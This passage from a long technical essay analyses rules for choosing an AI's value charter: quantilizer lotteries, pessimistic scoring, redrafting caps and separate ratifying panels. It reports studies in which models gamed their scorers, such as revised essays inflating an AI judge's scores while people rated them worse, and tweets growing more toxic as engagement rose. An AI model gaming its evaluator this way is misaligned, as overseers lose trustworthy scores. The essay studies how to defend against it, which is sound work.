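| Draw from the top 18% | 5.5 | 1.70 nats | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Draw from the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 nats | 12.7 | 6.1 |
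| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 nats | 18.1 | 8.7 |

At the same average level, the lottery's multiplier is little more than half that of best-of-10, but its KL divergence is higher. Best-of-10 occasionally picks a charter from the lower part of the ranking, which keeps its distribution closer to the base, whereas the lottery never picks from the bottom 82 per cent. The lottery therefore limits the worst case without reducing every measure of selection pressure. Someone who feared a single disastrous charter would prefer it, but it might not suit those who wanted the outcome to resemble the proposer's ordinary drafts.

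The lottery also doesn't separate quality from appeal. When it draws from the top ten of 100 charters, the winner's expected approval is 12.5 points above average, with 6.0 points from quality and 6.0 from appeal. Picking the charter with the highest approval gives 8.7 points of each, so in the normal model the lottery only weakens selection, lowering both gains equally.

A random draw does better when the most-approved charters are misleading in a way that the next-best ones are not. In the earlier example, one charter in 100 contained a disarming passage that added 30 points of approval but no quality, and the most-approved of 200 charters had an expected quality of only 3.4. A draw from the top 20 of those 200 picks a charter with the passage about 10 per cent of the time, and its expected quality is 5.6. In the reassurance example, where charters first improve and then get worse as they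 become more reassuring, the most-approved of 1,000 charters had an expected quality of 2.9. A draw from the top 10 per cent gives about 4.7 whether the pool holds 100 charters or 10,000.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes how, in reward models, best-of-n concentrates on the top of the ranking, so a defect in the top percentile can decide the outcome while hardly affecting the averages that developers usually check. The best of 1,000 charters nearly always comes from the top 1 per cent, but a random draw from the top 10 per cent falls in that top 1 per cent only one time in ten.

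If the highest scorers are the most suspect, a developer could exclude them too, for example by drawing from the top 10 per cent of charters but leaving out the top 1 per cent. In the model with the disarming passage, this raises expected quality from 5.6 to 6.0. In the normal model, where the highest scorers are the best, it lowers expected quality from 6.1 to 5.7. The multiplier rises slightly, to 11, because fewer charters share the probability. This variant is worth considering only when a developer has a specific reason to distrust the top scores.

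The lottery's advantage over a small pool also depends on how much effort scoring takes. Suppose each of the 200 ratifiers has time to read ten charters in half an hour. With a pool of ten, they all read every charter, and the winner's expected quality is 5.3. With a pool of 100, each charter gets only 20 scores, so luck affects the ranking more, and a random draw from the top ten has an expected quality of 5.2. Both rules have a multiplier of 10, so the ratifiers gain nothing from the bigger pool. The lottery is more useful when a reward model does most of the scoring, or when nobody can be sure that the developer has kept to the permitted number of drafts.

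There is some evidence from robotics that spreading the choice over high scorers doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a weighted lottery, similar to soft best-of-n, on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, the lottery helped only modestly. Weighting high scores too strongly favored actions whose scores were overestimated, while weighting them too weakly disregarded useful scores.

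### The same rule under another name

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) arrive at the quantilizer while pursuing a different goal, a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. Their method maximises the average score minus a penalty on any probability above M times what the base distribution assigns, where the developer chooses M.

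The penalty for each unit of excess probability equals the highest possible score. Moving probability to a better draft can never gain more than that, so going above the limit never helps. Below the limit there is no penalty, so the best policy gives the highest-scoring drafts M times their base probability until no probability is left. This is a random draw from the top 1/M of drafts, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block don't cite Taylor's paper, so they appear to have found the rule independently.

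They judge the rule by its win rate, which is the probability that the selected draft is truly better than a random one. Let ε be the rate at which the score and the truth disagree about which of two random drafts is better. Compared with some ideal policy, the shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times:

(ideal policy's probability in excess of M times the base) + M × ε + 1/N

The first term accounts for good drafts that the ideal policy would make more likely than the rule allows. The second accounts for errors in the score. Its factor of M arises for the same reason as Taylor's 1/q. A rule that makes no draft more than M times as likely can't make disagreements more than M times as common. The last term comes from ranking a finite pool, and it shrinks as the pool grows. For ordinary best-of-N, the error term is instead N × ε × log(1/ε), which keeps growing with N.

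Sriraman and Block nevertheless expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice. They prove that, with a well-chosen number of drafts, its win rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. Their own variant has the same guarantee and doesn't deteriorate at large N, but the developer still has to choose M well.

But win rate is a poor standard for choosing values. A rule can beat a random charter 95 per cent of the time whether its failures are slightly worse than average or disastrous. Sriraman and Block explain that best-of-n does well on win rate because rare drafts with extreme true rewards hardly affect win rate. They also show that a low rate of disagreement can't guarantee a good average true reward. Their defence of best-of-n therefore doesn't address the risk of a rare, very harmful charter.

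Their guarantee also tells us little when approval is only a rough guide to quality. In the normal model, the more approved of two charters is the worse one 26 per cent of the time. With M = 4, the error term is already above 1, the most a win rate can fall short by. The lottery does much better in this model than the guarantee implies, because the errors are not arranged in the worst possible way.

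### Lowering the scores of doubtful drafts

Another approach is to be pessimistic about scores that might be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises a policy by its chi-squared divergence (χ²-divergence) from the base distribution. This divergence is based on the squares of the factors by which selection changes each draft's probability, so the penalty grows quickly when selection makes a draft many times more likely.

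The resulting policy also draws at random from the drafts above a cutoff, but a draft's multiplier rises linearly with its score, whereas a quantilizer gives all of these drafts the same multiplier. The choice between them depends partly on what the developer knows about the errors. The flat multiplier gives the best guarantee if the developer knows only the average harm in the base distribution, while the sloping one makes better use of the scores' average squared error if that is known.

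Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several language models. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy with best-of-n first rose and then fell, but accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. Beyond a certain number of candidates, the reward model's score also stopped rising under InferenceTimePessimism.

Later work has been less favourable to the χ² method. Sriraman and Block report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice, either reaching higher performance or needing fewer samples. They also construct cases where the χ² method's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than their own method's. Block is an author of both papers, so he is partly revising his own earlier work.

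He is also an author of *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which argues that the χ² method is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Its method adjusts the individual scores instead. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and it predicts poorly for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the network's prediction error, a penalty called caution, from each score and then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted score.

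The experiments used a small Llama model, with up to 512 answers per question. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well it performs on unfamiliar questions. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any number of answers, and the second is the accuracy with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
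| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage from large pools but didn't remove it. On the two less familiar tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. One example suggests why. Of 1,000 answers to a question, the one the reward model scored highest was long, detailed and wrong, and with the penalty it fell to 996th place.

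The penalty on unusual texts is harder to justify for charters. Correct answers to a school mathematics problem usually resemble each other, but one charter may be better than the rest because it contains an argument they lack. The penalty would also favour conventional views about future people, which may be the views that need correcting, and it wouldn't penalize a disarming passage that many charters share.

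Pessimistic scoring of this kind doesn't lower the multiplier either, because the method still picks the highest-scoring of n drafts. A harmful charter that looks typical and appealing can still become n times as likely. Pessimistic scoring could work well as a warning, however. If the winning charter is very unlike anything the reward model was trained on, the developer should ask people to score it before relying on the model's score.

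### Trust in the base distribution

All the lottery's guarantees are relative to the base distribution. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a "trusted" distribution should come from. MIRI's summary suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them, which works only if ordinary human actions are reasonably safe. For charters, the base distribution is whatever the proposer tends to write, and approval-based training may already have made those drafts more appealing.

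A developer can test the base distribution by giving random draft charters to the slow panel, the people who work through hard cases over several months. Suppose the panel examines 300 of them and finds none harmful. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of all the proposer's charters are harmful in ways the panel would recognise. A draw from the top 10 per cent could still pick a harmful one up to 10 per cent of the time. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the panel would have to examine about 3,000 charters without finding a harmful one.

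The panel probably can't do that many careful readings. The developer could use automated checks to find obvious faults and keep the panel for subtler ones, but the guarantee would then depend on the checks. Using drafts from several models also helps a little. If four models from different developers each write a quarter of the drafts, a fault that only one model has can affect at most a quarter of the base distribution.

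A random draw cannot correct a slant that the whole pool shares. If 30 per cent of the charters neglect people in the distant future, the limit for a draw from the top 10 per cent is ten times that rate, or 300 per cent, which provides no guarantee. The usual reply is that every rule for choosing among the same drafts has this problem, so the drafts themselves have to change, through different instructions or different proposers.

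That reply is right when every draft has the slant. When a few drafts lack it, the lottery can do worse than best-of-n, because it limits the chance of picking a rare excellent charter just as it limits the chance of picking a rare harmful one. Suppose 95 per cent of charters have the slant, and ratifiers recognise it and give their highest scores to the other 5 per cent. Best-of-100 then picks a charter without the slant 99 per cent of the time. A random draw from the top ten of 100 picks one without it only about half the time, because on average five of the ten have the slant.

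MIRI's summary mentions two further weaknesses, one of which arises when typical options are very good or very bad. Suppose half of all charters do 100 points of good that the scores don't show, and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. The hidden effects of a random charter are zero on average. But if ratifiers happen to prefer the harmful half, a draw from the top 10 per cent does 100 points of hidden harm every time. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which limits hidden harm but doesn't preserve hidden benefits. When hidden harms and benefits could both be large, only a completely random draft is sure to do no worse than the base distribution. When no charter could do much hidden harm, the developer may as well take the one with the highest score.

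The other weakness appears when people use the rule repeatedly. Suppose a charter has two clauses, and people draw each one separately from the top 12.5 per cent. Each draw has a multiplier of 8, so some pairs of clauses become 64 times as likely. Two harmless clauses can be harmful together, for example if one gives the AI wide discretion in emergencies and the other defines emergencies loosely. Drawing complete charters from the top 12.5 per cent keeps the multiplier at 8.

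### Setting the fraction

The developer can use the guarantee to choose q. If the average harm in the base distribution is h and the developer will accept an expected harm of r, q should be at least h/r. For example, if one charter in 1,000 is harmful and the developer accepts a risk of one in 50, q should be at least 5 per cent.

Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody knows how to estimate the first number or choose the second. They also see a temptation in being able to adjust the risk. Accepting more of it, by making q smaller, will seem to improve the results until they fail, possibly without warning. The reassurance example shows how this could happen:

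| Fraction kept | Gain in approval | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 16.8 | 2.6 |

A developer who saw only the approval column would keep making q smaller. But keeping half the charters would make q too large, because many mediocre ones would enter the draw.

When the gap between measure and goal has a thick tail, selection may need to be very weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can then be counterproductive to keep a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the developer should keep about half the candidates. In the normal model, the correlation between approval and quality is 0.69, so the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which would mean no selection at all. That is too strict for the normal model, where selection always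 helps, but it shows how much the right fraction depends on the tails, which can't be determined from approval scores.

Drawing instead among all charters within a few points of the winner would keep out mediocre ones, but it would give up the guarantee. If a seductive charter scores 20 points more than any other, it is the only one in range and is certain to win, just as it would be under best-of-n. Drawing from a fixed fraction of the charters protects people in this case.

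It seems best to fix q in advance, based on what the slow panel found in random drafts, and to publish it before anyone sees the scores. This removes the temptation to adjust q afterwards, but the harm rate remains uncertain. The value of q that best balances good drafts against persuasive ones depends on how approval and quality are related.

The rule could also disappear after one use. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent using quantilization has no special reason to keep using it when improving itself or building new agents. Similarly, a charter chosen by lottery could require that its replacement be the draft with the most votes. The developer can prevent this by keeping the selection rule in a separate document that a charter can't change.

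### Is a lottery over values legitimate?

Many people would find it strange to choose an AI's values by chance, especially when the ratifiers clearly prefer another charter to the one drawn. Limiting the draw to charters that people have rated highly partly addresses this concern. The developer can also require every charter in the draw to reach a minimum score, and let the ratifiers accept or reject the winner. If they reject it, the developer should not simply draw again, because redrawing until a charter passes would bring back much of the selection pressure.

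Some research funders already use partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer grants, for unconventional research, this way. Assessors decide which proposals meet the criteria, and the council then draws at random from those to choose which to fund. The British Academy has used a similar method for its small grants since 2022.

Funding lotteries are only a partial precedent for charters. Funders use them largely because reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar merit, and a draw divides money fairly among applicants with similar claims. With 200 ratifiers, sampling noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, while in the normal model the top charter of 100 leads the tenth by 8.7 points on average, so the ratifiers do prefer it. The developer would have to tell them that the lottery exists because their preference may be mistaken, which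 is much harder to accept than a tie-break.

There are also many grants, and an unsuccessful applicant can apply again, whereas a charter applies to everyone the AI affects, most of whom never took part in the scoring. This makes the result of a single draw matter more, but it doesn't obviously favour choosing the top-scoring draft. People in the distant future have no more say when 200 ratifiers choose a winner than when they choose ten finalists, and those future people would bear the consequences if an appealing draft turned out to be a mistake.

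The lottery would probably be easier to defend if the ratifiers agreed to it before they read any charters. Nobody would have a favourite yet, and the developer could use the actual numbers to explain the trade-off between a gain on average and a limit on the worst case. The draw should be public. The developer could publish the list of finalists and then use a source of randomness it doesn't control, such as the next result of a national lottery, so that it couldn't redraw in private until it got a charter it liked.

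## Limiting the rounds of redrafting

When ratifiers reject a charter, the proposer can write another. Each new attempt is another chance for a poor charter to pass, so redrafting adds selection pressure even if the ratifiers consider only one draft per round. How much it adds depends on what the proposer learns between rounds. In independent redrafting, the proposer learns nothing and writes each charter from scratch. In adaptive redrafting, it sees how the ratifiers responded and revises its draft to suit them.

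### Independent redrafting

Suppose the ratifiers adopt the first charter whose mean score clears a fixed bar, and let p be the share of the proposer's possible charters that would clear it. A failed charter has no effect on the next one, so the adopted charter is a random draw from those that would pass. This procedure is the same as a quantilizer with q = p, and it can make a charter up to 1/p times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

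It also takes 1/p rounds, on average, to find a charter that passes. A stricter bar therefore raises the number of rounds and the multiplier together. In the normal model, with the bar and the quality both in points above the average draft:

| Bar | Charters that pass | Multiplier, and average number of rounds | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 24% | 4 | 4.5 |
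| 10 | 8% | 12 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 2% | 53 | 8.5 |

Capping the process at k rounds also limits the chance of adopting a harmful charter to at most k times the base rate, as with best-of-n. If one charter in 1,000 is harmful, a cap of ten rounds keeps that chance to at most 1 per cent. This limit holds even if ratifiers tire and lower their standards as the rounds go on, which would make p impossible to determine.

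Capping the number of rounds makes it more likely that no charter passes, without improving the charters that do. With the bar at 10 points and a cap of five rounds, the procedure ends without a charter 65 per cent of the time.

Ending without a charter is the right result when every draft is bad. Suppose a mistake in the proposer's instructions makes every charter unsuitable, and the ratifiers mostly notice, but each charter still has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent within 10 rounds and 64 per cent within 20. Without a cap on the number of rounds, one is certain to pass eventually. A 5 per cent chance is realistic. With a panel of 200, a charter that the wider public would score 2.3 points below the bar passes about 5 per cent of the time.

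### What changes when the proposer learns

Adaptive redrafting can go much further in the same number of rounds. Suppose a charter has 25 places where the wording could go either of two ways, and these choices together account for all the variation in the normal model. The proposer starts with random wordings and changes one at a time. After each change, the developer reports only whether the panel's mean score rose, and the proposer keeps the change if it did. The panel scores 26 versions in all, so a fair comparison is the best of 26 separate drafts:

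| Procedure | Gain in approval | From quality | From appeal | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 26 separate drafts | 14.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| One draft revised after 25 yes-or-no answers | 28.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1.1 |

Revision doubles the gains in both quality and appeal, but it increases the multiplier far more. Taking the best of 26 drafts makes a charter at most 26 times as likely, while revision reliably produces one particular combination of wordings that the proposer would otherwise write about once in 34 million attempts.

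A limit of k times the base rate therefore no longer holds, but counting the possible sequences of answers gives a weaker one. There are at most 2ᵏ sequences of k yes-or-no answers. If the proposer would end up with a harmful charter with probability at most h after any fixed sequence, the overall probability is at most 2ᵏ × h, however the ratifiers answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to statistics. Ten answers give a factor of 1,024, so with a base rate of one in 1,000 the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

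The factor falls back to k if the ratifiers say only yes or no to each complete charter and the procedure stops at the first yes. Every earlier answer is then a no, so only k sequences of answers can lead to a charter, one for each round in which the first yes could come. The proposer could therefore just as well have written all its drafts in advance.

### How much a panel's luck can add

Some of what a proposer learns from a panel is true only of that panel. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study the same problem among researchers who explore a set of data, let each result guide the next analysis, and report whatever looks most interesting. They prove a limit on how far the reported figure overstates the truth, on average:

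selection bias ≤ σ√(2I)

For charters, selection bias is the gap between the adopted charter's score from this panel and the score that everyone eligible to serve would have given it. The noise in a charter's score has standard deviation σ, which is 1.4 points for 200 ratifiers, and its tails must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. The mutual information I, in nats, measures how much the choice of charter reveals about the panel's noise. If the developer picked a charter without seeing any scores, both I and the bias would be zero.

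The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that whenever a particular charter wins, the panel's noise on that charter averages Δ instead of zero.
2. For noise with such light tails, moving the average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) from the ordinary distribution.
3. I is at least the average of these divergences over all the charters that might win, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I.
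4. The average of Δ can't exceed the square root of the average of Δ², which gives the limit.

Russo and Zou also show that information adds up over rounds. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so k answers carry at most 0.69k nats, and the bias is at most 1.18σ√k. With 200 ratifiers, this upper bound is 3.7 points after five answers and 8.3 points after 25.

The limit is fairly close to what can happen. If all the wordings in the example were equally good and equally appealing to the public, they would differ only in how they matched the panel's quirks, and 25 answers would raise the charter's score with that panel by 5.6 points. The best of 26 separate drafts would gain only 2.8. In the full example, noise adds 1.1 points, because quality and appeal decide most of the answers. Similarly, Russo and Zou find that bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the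 rest, since luck then has little influence on the choice.

Written critiques can reveal much more than votes. A ratifier who sends one of a thousand distinguishable comments conveys up to 6.9 nats, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. If all 200 ratifiers did so, the limit on bias would be 74 points, which rules out almost nothing on a 100-point scale. The true bias would be far smaller, because many critiques repeat one another and most concern the charter's actual faults. But the proposer can also learn from critiques who is on the panel. If the panel happens to include a dozen foresters, adding a clause about forests might raise each of their scores by 30 points. That would raise the panel's mean score by 1.8 points, though the clause would matter little to another panel.

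Russo and Zou's result covers only differences between one panel and the wider public. It does not limit the effect of a statement's appeal, which raises scores in both groups.

The number of answers does limit how much appeal can grow, though loosely. In the wording example, the final charter would be an ordinary random draft if the answers were fixed in advance. Therefore, k real answers can move its distribution by at most 0.69k nats, and by Mroueh's limit average appeal can rise by at most 5.9√k points, or 13 points after five answers. This limit assumes that the proposer has no information about what people find appealing beyond what its ordinary drafts reflect.

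### An early experiment with repeated revision

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated revision can raise the scores a judge gives a text without improving the text. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as judge, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and the essay as a whole. Another copy acted as author and revised the essay in response. This was repeated for five rounds. The judge and the author were each given either one or three previous rounds, and the four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays for each model.

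The researchers then recruited 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay using the same criteria as the judge, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were close to people's for the original essays but far higher than people's for the revised ones. By the last round, people thought the essays were getting worse, while the judge's scores stayed high. Pan and colleagues print one sequence that shows how this can happen. The judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author polished a few phrases and added two general sentences at the end about trust, leadership and collaboration. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

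The judge's scores rose largely because it had seen the earlier rounds. When Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen those rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was widest when the judge and the author had both seen three rounds, and it was not statistically significant when they had seen different numbers of rounds.

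This matters most for developers who use simulated ratifiers between rounds, since they may well use one model for both jobs. The experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to give a simulated ratifier only the current charter and not the critiques that led to it. The evidence about human ratifiers is less direct. They may be inclined to reward changes they asked for, but everyone in this experiment read each essay fresh.

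Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly revise tweets to win more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic as well. Redrafting a charter to win approval could have similar side effects on anything the ratifiers fail to notice.

### Limiting what the proposer learns

The simplest remedy is a fixed cap on rounds. The developer should announce it before the first draft and count every round towards it, including rounds from abandoned attempts. If the developer runs ten rounds, gives up and starts again with another ten, the chance that an unsuitable charter passes by luck rises from 40 to 64 per cent, the same as with a cap of 20.

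Coarse feedback makes each round safer. Ratifiers could answer only yes or no, or choose their main objection from a fixed list. If the developer reports only the most common of eight objections, the proposer receives at most 2.1 nats of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers give.

Russo and Zou suggest setting an information budget in advance and stopping when the answers have used it up. If a developer will accept up to 3 points of bias from a panel of 200, the budget is 2.25 nats, enough for three yes-or-no answers. With a panel of 2,000, scores are less noisy and the budget grows to 22.5 nats, or 32 answers. These budgets are cautious because they assume that every answer is entirely about the panel's quirks.

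The developer could also add random noise to the scores it reports. Russo and Zou prove that, with the right amount of noise, the error after k answers grows only as the fourth root of k, whereas exact answers can let it grow as the square root. The benefit is large after thousands of answers but small after five.

Machine learning competitions face a similar problem. Entrants submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard scores them all on the same hidden data, so entries can gradually come to fit chance patterns in that data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an entrant who submits random guesses, keeps those that are right more than half the time, and combines them by majority vote. In their test, the combined entry did well on the leaderboard, which used 4,000 hidden labels, but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

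Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Since scores have an upper limit, an entrant can clear the margin only a limited number of times, and learns almost nothing from all other submissions. The possible error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. When Blum and Hardt tried the random-guessing strategy against the Ladder, the leaderboard's error was no larger than chance would explain among that many random entries.

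They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest with 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable.

With charters, a margin of 2 points would work well against the panel's quirks. If the 25 wordings in the example differed only by noise, a single change would typically move the mean score by about half a point, and the Ladder would hide nearly all of these changes. But it would show about half of the improvements that come from quality and appeal, without distinguishing quality from appeal.

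The Ladder's formal guarantee is also of little use for a panel this small. With 200 ratifiers and ten rounds, it ensures only that the reported best score is probably within about 50 points of the true value. The guarantee assumes too that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a developer who runs several proposers before one panel should count their rounds together.

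Dwork and colleagues offer another method, the reusable holdout, which would let the proposer read full critiques from some of the ratifiers. Adapted to charters, it works like this:

1. The developer splits the 200 ratifiers into a working group and a holdout group of 100 each. The proposer sees everything the working group writes.
2. Both groups score each revision, but only a computer program sees the holdout group's scores.
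3. If the two mean scores are close, the program reports the working group's score and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the revision has probably come to fit the working group's quirks. The program reports the holdout group's score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that the proposer can't work out the holdout score by finding exactly where the threshold lies. Most checks don't use up the holdout set, because agreement reveals so little about it. With a holdout set of n people, the number of revisions the program can check grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of failed checks grows more slowly than n². But groups of 100 are small for this purpose. Chance alone gives the difference between their mean scores a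 standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the threshold would have to be several points wide.

Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout protects against appeal, which raises both groups' scores alike. In the wording example, noise accounts for 1.1 points of the gain and appeal for 13.8. A developer with a panel of a few hundred should therefore prioritize the cap and coarse feedback.

### When the rounds run out

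A cap requires a fallback that takes effect if no charter passes. The fallback influences what ratifiers will accept in the last round, because they then compare the charter with the fallback rather than with a better charter that might come later.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this situation for public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes a single proposal, and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100, and that voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The official can then win approval for a budget of up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and up to 200 if the fallback is zero.

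The worse the fallback, the more the official can get voters to approve. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one larger than any of them wanted.

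Oregon later provided a test. Until 1987, if voters there rejected a school district's budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the threat of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets.

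Even when the proposer has no hidden aims, a bad fallback leads ratifiers to accept bad charters. In the normal model, suppose ratifiers in the last round accept any charter that scores above the fallback. If the fallback scores 10 points below the average draft, 92 per cent of charters pass, and the adopted charter is on average only 0.6 points better than a random draft.

The developer may also have reasons to want a charter approved, such as a release date. In that case it resembles the school superintendents Romer and Rosenthal describe, who may sincerely believe that a larger budget is good for the community. A developer that controls the instructions, the number of rounds and the fallback has a lot of influence over the result, even if every vote is fair.

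The fallback should therefore be tolerable, and someone other than the developer should approve it before drafting starts. An existing charter is the natural choice. For a new system without one, people could write a cautious interim charter that limits the AI to uses few would object to. Having no charter is probably the worst fallback, because ratifiers would accept almost anything to avoid it.

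Expiry dates need the same care. Romer and Rosenthal warn that forcing government programmes to justify their budgets from zero every few years could raise spending, because legislators would approve too large a budget rather than lose a programme they value. Similarly, if a charter expired with nothing to replace it, ratifiers might accept a poor successor rather than have no charter. They could more easily refuse it if the previous charter came back into force.

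The fallback should also stay the same in every round. Letting each round's winner become the new fallback gives whoever makes the proposals a great deal of power, even if developers do it so that the text can only improve. Suppose three groups each receive 30 units of some benefit and the proposer's side receives 10. The proposer can offer the first two groups 31 each and the third nothing. Once that passes, it can offer the second group 32, the third 1 and the first nothing. In a third vote, it can offer the first group 1, the third 2 and the second nothing. The proposer's side then has 97 units, even though a majority gained in every vote.

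The groups in this example are short-sighted, but foresight may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in many settings an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial fallback, even when voters anticipate what she will do. An honest proposer wouldn't plan such a sequence, but a series of majority votes against a moving fallback can still drift a long way from what any majority would have chosen at the start, and ratifiers would have no fixed text to help them notice the drift.

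### The case for more rounds

All these limits have a drawback, because critique also repairs real faults. A ratifier may notice that two clauses contradict each other, or that a charter about future people never mentions those who will be born with serious illnesses. A draft written from scratch would lose the rest of a good text and might repeat the mistake. In the wording example, revision achieved twice as much quality as choosing among separate drafts, with the same amount of reading.

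The essay experiment also offers some support for this. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Even with GPT-3.5, people thought the grammar kept improving, but the improvement they saw on the other criteria stopped after one round or reversed in the last few.

A grammatical error is either there or it isn't, unlike a weakness in depth or style, so a reviser can't easily satisfy the judge without fixing it. The same may be true of some faults in charters, such as contradictions, false statements and cases that no clause covers. If so, more rounds of redrafting are fairly safe when critics look for these faults, but risky when ratifiers say how the charter makes them feel.

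Each additional round also adds human judgement. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh labels in each training round reduces overoptimization, because the reward model is then trained on outputs from the current version of the model. A human panel that reads each revision can likewise catch problems that were not in the first draft.

Most participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred the revised texts, but more appealing wording could explain part of that preference.

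A developer could strictly cap the rounds of revision made in response to ratifiers' scores and general comments, perhaps allowing one round with written critiques and then one or two in which ratifiers answer only yes or no. Critics who never see the approval scores could still report checkable faults for as many rounds as they keep finding them. Each report would have to name the clause and describe a case in which it fails, and a second reader would confirm the fault from the text.

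Some complaints will be hard to classify. "The charter says too little about people alive today" may point to a missing protection, or it may be a request for reassurance that wouldn't change what the AI does. Asking the ratifier for a case where the AI would act wrongly under the current text should show which kind most complaints are, though a ratifier with a sound objection may not be able to think of one.

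## Separate panels for choosing and for ratifying

People who have spent several rounds shaping a charter may find it hard to reject. Their scores also include any luck that helped it win. A developer can avoid both problems by splitting the ratifiers into two panels. The first scores the drafts and picks a winner. The second, whose members took no part in shaping or choosing that charter, then decides between it and the fallback.

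The fresh panel should vote only once. If the developer convened another panel after each refusal, one would eventually approve the charter by chance.

### What a fresh panel catches

In the additive model, a fresh panel removes the noise from the winner's score and leaves everything else. The next table gives the average lead of the best of 100 charters over the pool, in points:

| People on the choosing panel | Lead with that panel | Lead with a fresh panel | Quality | Appeal |
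|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 18.1 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The score falls by 6 of 21 points on re-test when 20 people choose, but by only 0.7 points when 200 do. With 20 people, a charter that looked far better than the fallback may turn out to be no better. Re-testing does not reduce the appeal in any row.

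The table also shows how much quality a developer loses by using separate panels. Assigning half of 200 people to each panel lowers quality by about 0.2 points, because 100 people choose slightly less well than 200. With only 20 people, the same split lowers it by 0.9 points.

A fresh panel is most useful after adaptive redrafting. By then the charter may have come to fit quirks of the choosing panel, such as having a dozen foresters, that a fresh panel is unlikely to share. A fresh panel also hasn't seen the earlier rounds. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, seeing earlier rounds inflated the model judge's scores, and it might inflate people's scores too.

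A single vote between the winning draft and a fixed fallback can only keep the winner or replace it with the fallback, so it can't make any draft more likely to take effect. If the first panel picks the best of ten drafts, no draft's multiplier exceeds ten, however easily fooled the second panel is.

### Correcting the score without a second panel

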